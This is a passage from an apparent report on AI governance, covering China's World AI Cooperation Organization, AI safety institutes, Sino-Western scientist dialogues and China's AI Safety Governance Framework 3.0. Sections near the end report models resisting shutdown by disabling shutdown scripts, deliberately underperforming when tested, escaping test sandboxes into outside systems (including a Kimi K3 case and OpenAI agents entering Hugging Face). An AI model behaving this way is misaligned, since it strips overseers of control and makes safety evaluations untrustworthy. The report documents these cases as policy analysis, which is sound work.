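António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said the most about safety. He called for mutually recognised standards for testing models, identifying risks and deciding who is liable for harm. These subjects are close to those on which China declined to sign at Bletchley and Seoul. Xi, by contrast, spoke of China's own rules, promising better laws, application standards and ethical guidelines to keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable", in Caixin Global's wording.

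Caixin Global's summary of the speeches does not mention loss of human control or AI-assisted biological weapons, but it is short and could easily have left them out. The Shanghai government does not say how many of the forums dealt with safety. WAIC has, however, given a platform to people who worry about advanced AI. At the 2025 conference, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, supported an international consortium to address emerging risks, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

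### From proposal to signature

Li proposed the new organisation in his keynote on 26 July 2025. Ma Zhaoxu, a senior foreign ministry official, said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, Outlook Business reported. The Chinese government described the proposal as a response to developing countries that wanted to close the digital divide, according to CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international channel.

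Xi raised the idea with the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies at their meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November 2025. Caixin Global reports that work on the organisation accelerated after China and Zambia promoted capacity-building at the UN headquarters, probably a reference to the May 2026 meeting of their Group of Friends. At a press conference on 17 June about a white paper on global governance, Chinese officials said that preparations for the organisation were speeding up, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

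Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before WAIC opened. Foreign minister Wang Yi signed for China. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the other signatories included the deputy prime ministers of Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, a deputy head of the Russian president's office and Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs. Ethiopia and Uzbekistan sent their technology ministers.

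Less than a year passed between the proposal and the ceremony, which is quick for a treaty that creates an international organisation. It helped that China wrote the proposal, offered the headquarters and did not need the agreement of the United States or the European Union. The treaty also seems to place few obligations on its members, which would have left less to negotiate.

### What the agreement sets up

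The foreign ministry's description of the agreement defines WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization". Its stated purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance on AI and to steer the technology in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Members commit to following the purposes of the UN Charter, but WAICO is not a UN agency, and Caixin Global describes it as operating outside the UN system.

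The fullest independent account of the structure comes from SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. SESEC is a project that follows Chinese standard-setting on behalf of European standards bodies. It describes two main organs:

- a Council, which takes the decisions, can set up subsidiary bodies and working groups, and can give observer status to non-member states and intergovernmental organisations
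- a Secretariat, which carries out what the Council decides

Any state can join. This is a real difference from the AI summits, where a government without an invitation has no way in.

WAICO's first priority is capacity-building, through policy exchanges, training, joint research and technological cooperation. The second is to act as a platform that matches countries looking for particular uses of AI with those who can provide them. Members would also build open-source systems together and cooperate on industrial projects. The third is to support the UN, including its Global Digital Compact.

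WAIC brings buyers and sellers together for four days a year, and the organisation's matching platform could do so permanently. China would be the main supplier in most cases, since no other signatory has an AI industry of comparable size. Its core AI industries were worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025, and it had over 6,200 AI companies, according to *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) by KBC, Kenya's public broadcaster.

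#### Standards and inspections

WAICO will have some role in standards, though accounts differ on how large. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists harmonising technical standards first among WAICO's main functions, followed by making systems work with one another and supporting open-source software. The RCC is a body for communications authorities in former Soviet states, and six of its members signed the agreement. SESEC does not include standards among the three priorities. Ma had said in 2025 that guidelines would come first, so capacity-building may have moved ahead of them during the negotiations.

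Harmonising standards means getting countries to use the same specifications or tests. If two members accept the same test for a medical AI system, a company that passes it in one country need not repeat it in the other. Shared standards could have an effect even if members had no legal duty to adopt them. Once several governments require a standard in public purchasing, companies have to meet it to win contracts.

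Neither SESEC nor the RCC mentions a power to inspect companies, examine models or punish a member that ignores a decision. The agreement is unlikely to contain one, given that China has stayed out of much weaker arrangements for testing models with other governments.

#### Voting, money and entry into force

SESEC's reference list includes a copy of the agreement on the Digital Watch website, so the text is public. But the accounts by SESEC, the RCC and the Chinese foreign ministry do not give the Council's voting rule, the source of its budget or how many countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

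The voting rule will largely determine how much China controls. If the Council decides by consensus, any member can block a proposal, and China could not impose a standard on Brazil or Indonesia. Under majority voting, China could be outvoted, but it could also pass a proposal that a large minority opposed. If votes depended on financial contributions, China would probably have the most votes. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative called for decisions by consensus, so consensus is the most likely rule, but the members may have agreed on something else.

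A secretariat that depends on the host for most of its budget would find it hard to criticise the host or choose projects the host disliked. Regular contributions from every member would make it more independent, but many of the signatories are poor and joined in the hope of receiving help.

#### The UN connection

In its 2023 initiative, China had called for talks on creating an AI body within the UN. Instead it founded one outside the UN with 28 other countries.

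Guterres does not seem to have objected. KBC reports that he attended the signing ceremony and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's initiative. He also said that "every nation needs a seat at the table" and that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. His presence gave WAICO some legitimacy but no UN mandate.

Guterres told the conference that more than 20 countries, including China, had joined a UN network for AI capacity-building, and that the UN would soon propose a global fund for AI development. If governments pay into that fund, it will either compete with WAICO for much of its work or become its partner.

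### Who signed, and who has ratified

SESEC lists the 29 founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization, including China. Eight more countries signed at the end of July.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
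| North, West and Central Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Senegal | Sudan, Togo |
| East and Southern Africa | Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, South Africa, Zambia | Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) confirms the eight later signatures. Dominica signed on 30 July and the other seven signed the next day, several through their ambassadors in Beijing.

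That brought the total to 37 countries by the start of August. On 9 November Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry put the total at 38, according to Yicai, but didn't name the new member. He called all 38 "founding members", a term the ministry had used in July for the original 29. The agreement may give that status to every country that signs before it takes effect.

The 37 countries on SESEC's list have nearly half of the world's land and people, according to a Chinese science exchange centre's estimate quoted by SESEC. A few large states account for most of this. China alone has more than a third of the group's population, and Russia, China and Brazil have most of its territory. The group makes up about a fifth of the UN's member states.

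Under the general law of treaties, a country that has signed but not ratified a treaty must avoid defeating its purpose but does not yet have to carry it out. China's legislature voted to ratify on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, Guo said that China was the first country to do so. He also spoke of moving the organisation towards full operation, so it was not yet fully operational.

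Russia followed within two weeks. Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reported on 18 November that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed a decree accepting the agreement, and that the Russian foreign ministry then had to notify China. China receives such notifications as the depositary, the government that keeps the treaty and records who has joined.

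*Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), from the Russian business news site Klerk.ru, gives 26 November as the date when both the agreement and the Russian decree entered into force. The date more likely applies to the decree. China had become the first country to ratify the agreement just 20 days earlier, so the agreement could have taken effect by then only if it requires very few ratifications.

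WAICO has a seat, a treaty and a long list of signatories, but no record of decisions or projects to judge it by. SESEC found that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance.

### Why countries joined or stayed out

The reasons governments give for joining are mostly about access to technology. Uzbekistan expects to attract "leading global expertise" and advanced technologies, according to Trend's *Uzbekistan becomes co-founder of World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). In Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026), the Ethiopian technology ministry presents membership as part of the country's commitment to AI and digital transformation. The ministry also mentions the organisation's aim of making AI beneficial, safe and fair, but does not describe a particular danger.

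Membership also gives a larger role to countries that have had little part in the AI summits. Of the 29 founders, only Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya joined the Bletchley Declaration, and the other 25 had no role in the first summit. In Shanghai those 25 became founders with seats on a Council, a larger role than most of them have had in any other AI forum except the UN.

A country may not need to join to get Chinese help. Xi offered 5,000 training places to developing countries in general, and his planned application centres will work through regional organisations. A government may still think that joining will improve its chances when China allocates this help.

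#### Pakistan

Pakistan, long one of China's closest partners and a major recipient of Belt and Road investment, sent its deputy prime minister and foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, to sign. It had no established place in Western-led AI groups to put at risk by signing. It did not attend the Bletchley summit or sign the San Francisco Declaration.

A government in this position has little to lose. Even if WAICO produces nothing, Pakistan has pleased an important partner. Russia's reasons may be similar. According to Vesti, Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said that AI would become another area of cooperation between Moscow and Beijing.

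#### Brazil

Loyalty to China is a weaker explanation for Brazil's signature in Shanghai. Brazil joined the Bletchley Declaration and was among the first sponsors of the American resolution on AI at the UN in March 2024, but it did not join the Seoul agreement to work on thresholds for severe risks. Its signature in Shanghai suggests that it wants a place in every forum that offers one, without committing itself to any.

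Brazil's interests also match what the organisation offers. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) lists joint research, technological exchange and more equal access among WAICO's aims. Brazil's universities and companies could contribute to such research, so the country could gain more than training courses.

It is the signatory that best supports China's claim that WAICO is more than a group of countries dependent on China. Mexico, Argentina, Colombia and Chile do not appear on SESEC's list, and the other Latin American founders (Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela) have all had hostile relations with the United States.

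#### India

India is the most conspicuous absence from SESEC's list, which includes the other four countries that BRICS is named after. The Shanghai Cooperation Organization had ten members when Li made his proposal in 2025, and all except India have since signed.

India has at least three likely reasons to stay out, inferred from its position. It wants to lead the Global South itself, and had hosted its own AI summit, focused on capacity-building, five months before the signing in Shanghai. It has an unresolved border dispute with China and limits Chinese involvement in its technology sector. It had also joined Pax Silica and wants American chips and investment.

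India's case shows that some governments care more about their relations with China than about the organisation's subject. India agrees with much of what WAICO is supposed to do, but with a permanent body in Shanghai, China would host work on an Indian priority.

#### Choosing between Washington and Beijing

None of the ten countries that signed the San Francisco Declaration is on the WAICO list. In the Gulf, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar signed the American text, and Oman signed the Chinese one. *Waico*, an opinion article in Singapore's Business Times, points out that no member of the G7 or the European Union was among the 29 founders. None of the eight countries that followed belongs to either group.

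The division is less clear in South-East Asia. Seven of the region's eleven states have signed, while Singapore, Thailand, the Philippines and Timor-Leste do not appear on SESEC's list. Thailand's prime minister nevertheless spoke at WAIC and praised cooperation with China on online crime.

Several WAICO signatories have also taken part in Western-led work on safety. Indonesia and Kenya joined the Seoul Ministerial Statement and signed in Shanghai two years later, adding WAICO to their involvement in the summits.

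American policy may make such positions harder to keep. Washington's new licence requirement for advanced chips covers Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, all WAICO founders. It also covers Thailand and Singapore, which had not joined, so it should not be read as a punishment for signing. But a country that cannot be sure of getting American chips has more reason to keep a Chinese supplier available.

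### WAICO and the AI summits compared

| | AI summit series | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Political declarations with no founding treaty | A treaty that countries sign and then ratify |
| Membership | None; each host draws up a guest list | Open to any state; 38 signatories by November 2026 |
| The two largest AI powers | China and the United States both accepted the Bletchley and New Delhi texts | China only |
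| Permanence | A new host each time and an ad hoc secretariat | A Council, a Secretariat and a headquarters in Shanghai |
| Safety content | Catastrophic harm at Bletchley and risk thresholds at Seoul; very little in New Delhi | A general aim of safe, ethical and trustworthy AI |
| Standards | Voluntary measures; testing work among a smaller group of states | Harmonising technical standards |
| Enforcement | None | No inspections or penalties in the published accounts |

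On paper, WAICO is a more solid institution than the summit series. The summits could end if no government offered to host the next one, while a treaty organisation continues until its members dissolve or abandon it. It can also employ staff, keep records and follow up on the previous year's promises, all of which the summits have struggled to do because each host starts again with its own priorities.

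A treaty can still be weak if it requires little of its members, and the published descriptions of WAICO consist of aims and functions. A member that never adopted any shared standard might not be breaking a rule. The Bletchley Declaration has no legal force, but it names specific dangers and says which models cause them. It tells readers more about what could go wrong with frontier AI than the published accounts of the Shanghai agreement do.

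The absence of the United States restricts what WAICO could do about those dangers. American companies build many of the most capable models, and WAICO cannot set limits that apply to them without their government. It could in principle set limits for Chinese developers, but China has shown no sign of wanting that. The United States and China have both taken part in the summits, which have not set limits for either country.

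KBC's article calls WAICO the world's first intergovernmental organisation for AI, which is true only if partnerships without a treaty do not count. SESEC sees WAICO as a counterpart to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, but oriented to developing countries. The Global Partnership is linked to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies.

### A missing institution or a Chinese one

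Xi called WAICO an answer to the call of the Global South, and Tokayev thought it could become a leading institution in shaping AI. The RCC hoped for rules that would reflect the interests of both countries still building their digital capacity and those already advanced.

They are right that there was a gap, particularly in 2023, and the summits have never had a permanent staff to organise training or find computing power. The New Delhi summit and the UN's work had narrowed the gap by 2026, but money and equipment remained in short supply. WAICO will fill that part of the gap only if China or other members pay for more than meetings.

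Critics fear that a separate organisation will split the governance of AI. SESEC sees WAICO as the result of years of Chinese effort to build an alternative system instead of accepting existing rules. But there are few international rules to split, and the agreement, as reported, does not prevent members from taking part in the summits or the UN's work.

A split in technical standards is a more realistic danger. If WAICO members adopt one way of testing a model and Western governments adopt another, companies will have to pass both, and products approved by one group may be unacceptable to the other. Guterres' proposal for mutual recognition would reduce the problem, since each group could keep its own procedures and accept the other's results. But the two sides would have to trust each other's tests, and they have not yet tested any model together.

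Multiple forums also strain small technology ministries, which may have only a handful of officials who understand AI. If those officials have to prepare for a summit, the UN's Global Dialogue, WAIC and a WAICO Council, they may contribute little to any of them and rely on drafts written by larger countries.

The concern about Chinese influence has the most evidence behind it. China proposed the organisation, hosts it, is the depositary of its treaty and was the first to ratify it. The Business Times argues that such a body can shape how the world uses AI even without formal authority. SESEC finds that most members have limited technical capabilities and compares the pattern to the Belt and Road. It leaves open whether WAICO will become a place for different approaches or lead members to adopt Chinese standards in practice.

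This could happen without any pressure, and not only through training courses. If governments buy systems that the matching platform recommends, the engineers who maintain those systems will prefer standards that fit them. Klerk.ru also reports that WAICO will help members align their national AI strategies. China's strategy would be the most detailed one available to most of them.

This kind of influence is common in development aid, and members may think the benefits justify it. Open-source models would partly protect them from becoming dependent on a Chinese supplier.

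How far China dominates WAICO will depend on details that the members can still influence. They could choose a head of the Secretariat from outside China, insist on consensus in the Council and open the matching platform to Indian, European or American suppliers. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa have the most leverage to press for such terms, because without these three countries WAICO would look much more like a group of China's closest partners.

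## Safety institutes and scientists' dialogues

Mutual recognition of safety tests, which Guterres proposed in Shanghai, would need institutions that can run the tests and trust each other's results. Outside China, these are mostly the AI safety institutes. In November 2024, ten of their sponsors formed an international network that did not include China. Three months later, China presented its own counterpart. Chinese and Western scientists have also stayed in private contact since 2023.

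### What institutes share and why rivals hesitate

A safety institute has more to offer a foreign counterpart than a statement of principles. It can share:

- test methods, such as a way to measure how much a model helps a beginner carry out a cyberattack
- results, including the points where a particular model's safeguards failed
- access to a model, sometimes before its release

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the British and American institutes as testing AI systems for skills that could help with biological or cyber attacks. The institutes also study "safety cases", which are a developer's structured arguments that its system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

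Sharing safety tests can reveal more to a rival than signing a summit declaration, which contains almost nothing that isn't already public. A good biological test reveals what its writers think an attacker would need to know. A list of prompts that defeat a safeguard is useful to attackers until the developer fixes the safeguard. Access to a model also makes distillation easier, and American security agencies already accuse DeepSeek and Alibaba of distillation. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Olcott and colleagues that such accusations create security concerns and political pressure that hold back cooperation.

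American policymakers also worry that technical cooperation could accidentally improve Chinese technology with military uses, according to Singer and colleagues. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the main Chinese safety research centres, is on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions. An American institute would need to be careful about what it sent there.

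China may be just as reluctant to share. *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, a podcast by the consultancy Trivium China with the technology analyst Kendra Schaefer, suggests that Beijing would withhold information after a serious AI incident. The prediction is based only on an analogy with China's behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic. But incident reports are among the most useful things governments could exchange, and they embarrass the country where the incident took place.

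Some exchanges carry much less risk. For example, a method for checking whether a model obeys a shutdown instruction gives little help to an attacker. Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. This shows that a government with close ties to the United States can cooperate with a Chinese institution on testing.

Foreign institutes can also test many Chinese models without any agreement, because the developers publish the weights. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British AI Security Institute test environment, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Chinese institutes cannot examine the leading American models in the same way, since OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights private. China would therefore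 gain more than Britain or the United States from an exchange of model access. Western institutes would mainly gain information about how Chinese developers trained their models and which safeguards they tried.

### The network formed without China

The US Commerce Department hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists the ten initial members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Their shared mission included technical research, model evaluations and standards.

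Kenya's membership shows that a country did not need a large AI industry to join. Kenya later also signed the agreement on China's World AI Cooperation Organization, so a country can work with both. China has far more AI research than most of the ten members, so a lack of research does not explain its absence.

DigiChina reports three that observers discussed in private:

- Chinese officials had been slow to set up an institute, because of friction between agencies or because they had never created a body of this type.
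- The organisers wanted to begin with like-minded partners and kept China out.
- Beijing feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not receiving an invitation.

DigiChina calls the background unclear and does not choose between the two explanations, but it concludes that the lack of an institute was at least part of the reason China did not join formally. Individual Chinese experts attended some of the San Francisco meetings, so the organisers had not ruled out all contact. The second explanation fits the earlier pattern, in which the smaller group from Bletchley's second day continued the work on testing. However, nobody has published an invitation list or a refusal that would settle the matter.

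The first explanation became much less convincing in February 2025, when China presented an institute. By then the network had its own problems. The United States, its first chair, had promised it $11 million, including $3.8 million through the foreign aid agency that the Trump administration then largely dismantled. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though the institute kept many of its functions.

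In May 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that governments could link the American centre with safety institutes around the world in a body led by the United States, with China as a possible member. Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S* reports that he compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It was unclear whether the Trump administration would accept China's participation. Beijing might also object, because it has long argued that the United Nations should be the main forum.

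### CnAISDA

China's counterpart to the institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), founded by a small group of scientists and policy scholars concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. The British and American institutes, created in 2023, gave them a model. At a conference of the Beijing Academy in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute. A month later, the Communist Party's leadership set a goal of building a system to supervise AI safety, without specifying which risks it should cover.

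Several groups then competed for the role. Beijing and Shanghai each gained an institute, and websites appeared purporting to represent a national one. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who leads the Beijing institute, had announced a Chinese AI safety network in June and presented a similar body at the United Nations in September.

The government avoided picking a winner by backing a network of existing institutions. CnAISDA made its debut on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit, hosted by Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. (MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) gives June 2025 as the founding date, four months after the launch.)

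CnAISDA's eight members are Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the Beijing Academy, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and two research bodies connected to the industry ministry. The better known of the two is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which tests AI models. The other, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has done little on AI safety. It coordinates industry associations, including the one for semiconductors, and part of its work serves the defence industry, which could worry a foreign institute deciding what to share.

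Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now leads a security research centre at Tsinghua, has been CnAISDA's most prominent advocate. She wrote that it had been "established with government support". Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not determine which department provided it. They think it may have been the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body.

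The British institute shows how much CnAISDA lacks:

| | British institute | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Form | New government body | Network of eight existing institutions |
| Budget | £50 million a year at its founding | No separate budget apparent by June 2025 |
| Staff | More than 100 | No dedicated staff apparent by June 2025 |
| Tests of frontier models | Runs its own | None of its own by June 2025 |
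| Main role | Testing and research, with international work alongside | Representing China abroad and advising the government |

Singer and colleagues conclude that the Chinese government probably backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions. They drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents, but no official told them this was the motive. They inferred it from what the government built. For example, the website was only in English, and the association's English name puts "safety" before "development" while its Chinese name reverses the order.

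The inference seems sound, because a government that wanted a national testing body would have given it testers. But it applies to the government, not to the scientists, who were warning about catastrophic risks before there was any official benefit in doing so. CnAISDA gives them a recognised position from which to raise these risks with foreigners and their own leaders.

The association's main known publication is a six-point initiative from the Paris event. It proposes making the United Nations the central platform for consultation and having safety institutes share best practices. The English version also calls on scientists and governments to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls only for early warnings about such systems and doesn't mention thresholds. This may just be loose translation, and the Chinese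 text is more explicit than the English on another point, where it proposes an international expert group for testing. But China had declined to join an agreement on risk thresholds at Seoul nine months earlier, so quoting the English version as a Chinese commitment could mislead readers.

Singer and colleagues expected the Shanghai AI conference in July 2025 to show how much influence CnAISDA had in China. CnAISDA hosted the conference's first plenary on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. This gave the subject more prominence, but a plenary does not produce test results that other institutes can use.

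CnAISDA's role abroad may already be shrinking. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the new organisation in Shanghai would replace it as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. That would suit Beijing's wish to lead a large group of countries, but it would not help China exchange tests with Britain or the United States, which are not members.

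### The scientists' channels

#### The International Dialogues

Andrew Yao is one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists. By mid-2025 the participants had issued three statements warning that advanced AI could threaten human existence if people misuse it or lose control of it. The first, an open letter signed in Oxford in October 2023, called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance. Xue Lan signed two of the three. He and Yao also helped write a 2024 article in the journal Science on managing extreme AI risks.

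Yao has warned about AI as bluntly in China as abroad. At the 2024 Shanghai conference he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans and said that people would be "eliminated" if they did nothing. This is some evidence that Chinese participants are not just telling foreigners what they want to hear.

Chinese and Western participants disagree on some points, including open models. Yoshua Bengio has warned that publishing the weights of ever more powerful models could lead to catastrophe. Fu Ying replied that open models may be easier to misuse, but that more people can find their faults. Her position also suits Chinese companies, which lead the market for open models.

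No government appears to have turned the dialogues' statements into rules. Their influence on Chinese policy is harder to judge. The official account of a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025 included a call for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Xi repeated nearly the same list in Shanghai in July 2026, adding that AI must always stay under human control. Singer and colleagues think the scientists behind CnAISDA may have influenced the leadership's thinking. The timing allows for this, but Chinese officials have also had other reasons to worry about AI, including its possible effect on their control of information.

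#### The International AI Safety Report

Chinese experts have also helped with the International AI Safety Report, the scientific assessment that Britain commissioned from Bengio after Bletchley. For the 2025 edition, Zeng Yi sat on the advisory panel, Zhang Yaqin was a senior adviser, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety research group in Beijing, was one of the writers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists Ng as a contributor.

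Contributors to the report agree on how to describe the evidence, which is easier than agreeing on what governments should do about it. China Daily reported that the 2026 edition highlighted the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework and safety commitments by 17 Chinese companies. Chinese policy has thus reached foreign readers through a report whose secretariat is in Britain, even though China is not in the institutes' network.

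#### Company visits and private meetings

Direct contact between AI companies and foreign experts is even less formal. In 2023, OpenAI and other American companies met Chinese experts twice in Geneva to discuss safety measures, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. The meetings became public only in 2024.

In October 2026 a Concordia delegation visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026) relays a Politico account of the trip. Brian Tse, Concordia's chief executive, and Ng said the talks covered Chinese research and a possible international effort to slow development of the most powerful systems. The group also met technology companies in New York and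 Washington. Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions that Concordia hosted.

American researchers asked Ng whether China would consider slowing down if the United States agreed to do the same, a question Amodei's essay had left open a month earlier. Concordia could explain how Chinese experts think about it but could not answer for the government. The visit produced no announced agreement, and neither government is known to have acted as a result.

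Tse argues that experts in the two countries largely agree about the risks but differ over how to frame and rank them, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). If he is right, private talks between them can at least help officials avoid some misunderstandings. Such talks are less suited to resolving the political dispute, as Xiao Qian's disappointment with Amodei's essay showed.

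### AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

On 14 September 2026, TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, released the third version of its AI safety governance framework, China's most detailed recent statement on these risks. A research academy and a technical centre connected to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) worked on the text with companies and other institutes, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The CAC supervised the drafting.

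The framework's treatment of loss of control has changed with each version. In 2024 the drafters wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that acquired resources, copied itself and sought power. In the second version, a year later, they added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. The Carnegie Endowment described the second version as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks.

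In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), loss of control is no longer only a future scenario. The drafters cite industry reports of models that:

- refused to stop after a user told them to shut down, and altered or disabled the shutdown script
- noticed that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done
- broke out of an isolated test environment and entered real outside systems in order to improve their scores

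The last example closely resembles the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, though the framework does not name a company. The framework warns that such behaviour could cause human intervention to fail and make safety tests unreliable. It also notes that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of this improvement will exceed their ability to predict and control it. American safety researchers would recognise all of these concerns.

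Other parts of the framework reflect Chinese priorities. The drafters call innovation and development the "first priority" and preventing risk the starting point of governance. They class foreign export controls that cut off chips and software as a supply chain risk, in the same list as poisoned training data and unreliable safeguards. They name the World AI Cooperation Organization as an authoritative platform for international cooperation. Although China promotes open models, the drafters describe safeguard problems with both open and closed ones. They write that outsiders cannot properly audit closed models, and that users can remove the protections from open models, after which the developer cannot repair every copy.

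The framework is guidance, so a Chinese developer could ignore one of its recommendations without breaking the law, unless a regulator had also put that recommendation into a binding rule. TC260 says the framework's purpose is to build consensus on good practice. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) describes its contents as recommendations and reports that a foreign ministry spokesman cited it the day after its release as part of China's effort to keep AI from "getting out of control".

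Ng's *AI Policy in China* describes Chinese policy as ranging from binding regulations to voluntary standards. Some of the framework's concerns have started to move towards the binding end. A policy issued in May 2026 by the CAC, the planning commission and the industry ministry requires developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Tse said would be the first in the world. The standard will be a better measure of official concern than the framework because companies will have to comply with it.

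### Does China have safety work to share?

One argument against including China in the institutes' work is that it has little to contribute. The evidence is strongest at the company level, where Concordia found that only five of China's ten leading firms had reported safety evaluation results. The other five may have run tests without publishing the results, but a foreign institute cannot learn from results it has not seen. The count also does not show how thorough the published evaluations were.

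Chan (2026) explains in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese developers must pass official tests before a public release, but most of the rules address political and social dangers, such as what a chatbot says about Taiwan. The test results would be of little use to a British institute studying biological weapons.

Scientists at Chinese research institutions created SALAD-Bench, a set of tests that covers help with weapons and cyberattacks, and wrote broad surveys of ways to keep AI aligned with human intentions. CAICT, the Beijing Academy and the Shanghai AI Laboratory all evaluate models, in some cases for catastrophic risks. Some of their tests check whether a model will advise a user on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of these evaluations is sometimes unclear.

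In July 2025, CAICT published safety evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* calls some of CAICT's tests intriguing and reports that they found high risks, but notes that most of the published results are anonymous. Anonymity probably helps persuade companies to take part, but it also prevents outsiders from checking a result against the model that produced it, which an exchange between institutes would require.

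The academy also ranks losing control of human-level AI as a medium-to-low priority because it considers this unlikely in the near term. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports both this ranking and CAICT's finding that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. A British institute might rank the two risks differently and still find the coding-model results valuable.

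Concordia AI runs its own independent evaluations. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that protections against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stalled. By August, its measures of risk had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. A Chinese safety group published these unwelcome findings, which counts against the idea that all AI safety work in China is for show.

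Some developers outside China also have weak safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to China's DeepSeek, America's xAI and France's Mistral. If poor company practice were a reason to keep a country out of the institutes' network, it would also count against the United States and France.

Safety ideas can reach China through company promises, without an official agreement. During the Paris summit, the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax followed Zhipu AI in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. An industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry wrote a domestic version, which DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and 14 other companies signed. Singer and colleagues consider this route promising because Chinese companies may accept a safety practice more easily when a Chinese body asks for it. But the promises are voluntary,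 and judging by Concordia's count, many leading firms still publish little.

China has enough safety research for a useful exchange, particularly on test methods. But it lacks a body that can share detailed results from named companies and that foreign governments would trust with their own results. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has proposed exploring mutual international recognition of evaluation results. He did so on 31 March 2026 at the first meeting of an expert group he chairs, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. One of the group's vice-chairs comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry, so a foreign institute would want to know whether its test results would reach the ministry.

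## Direct talks between Washington and Beijing

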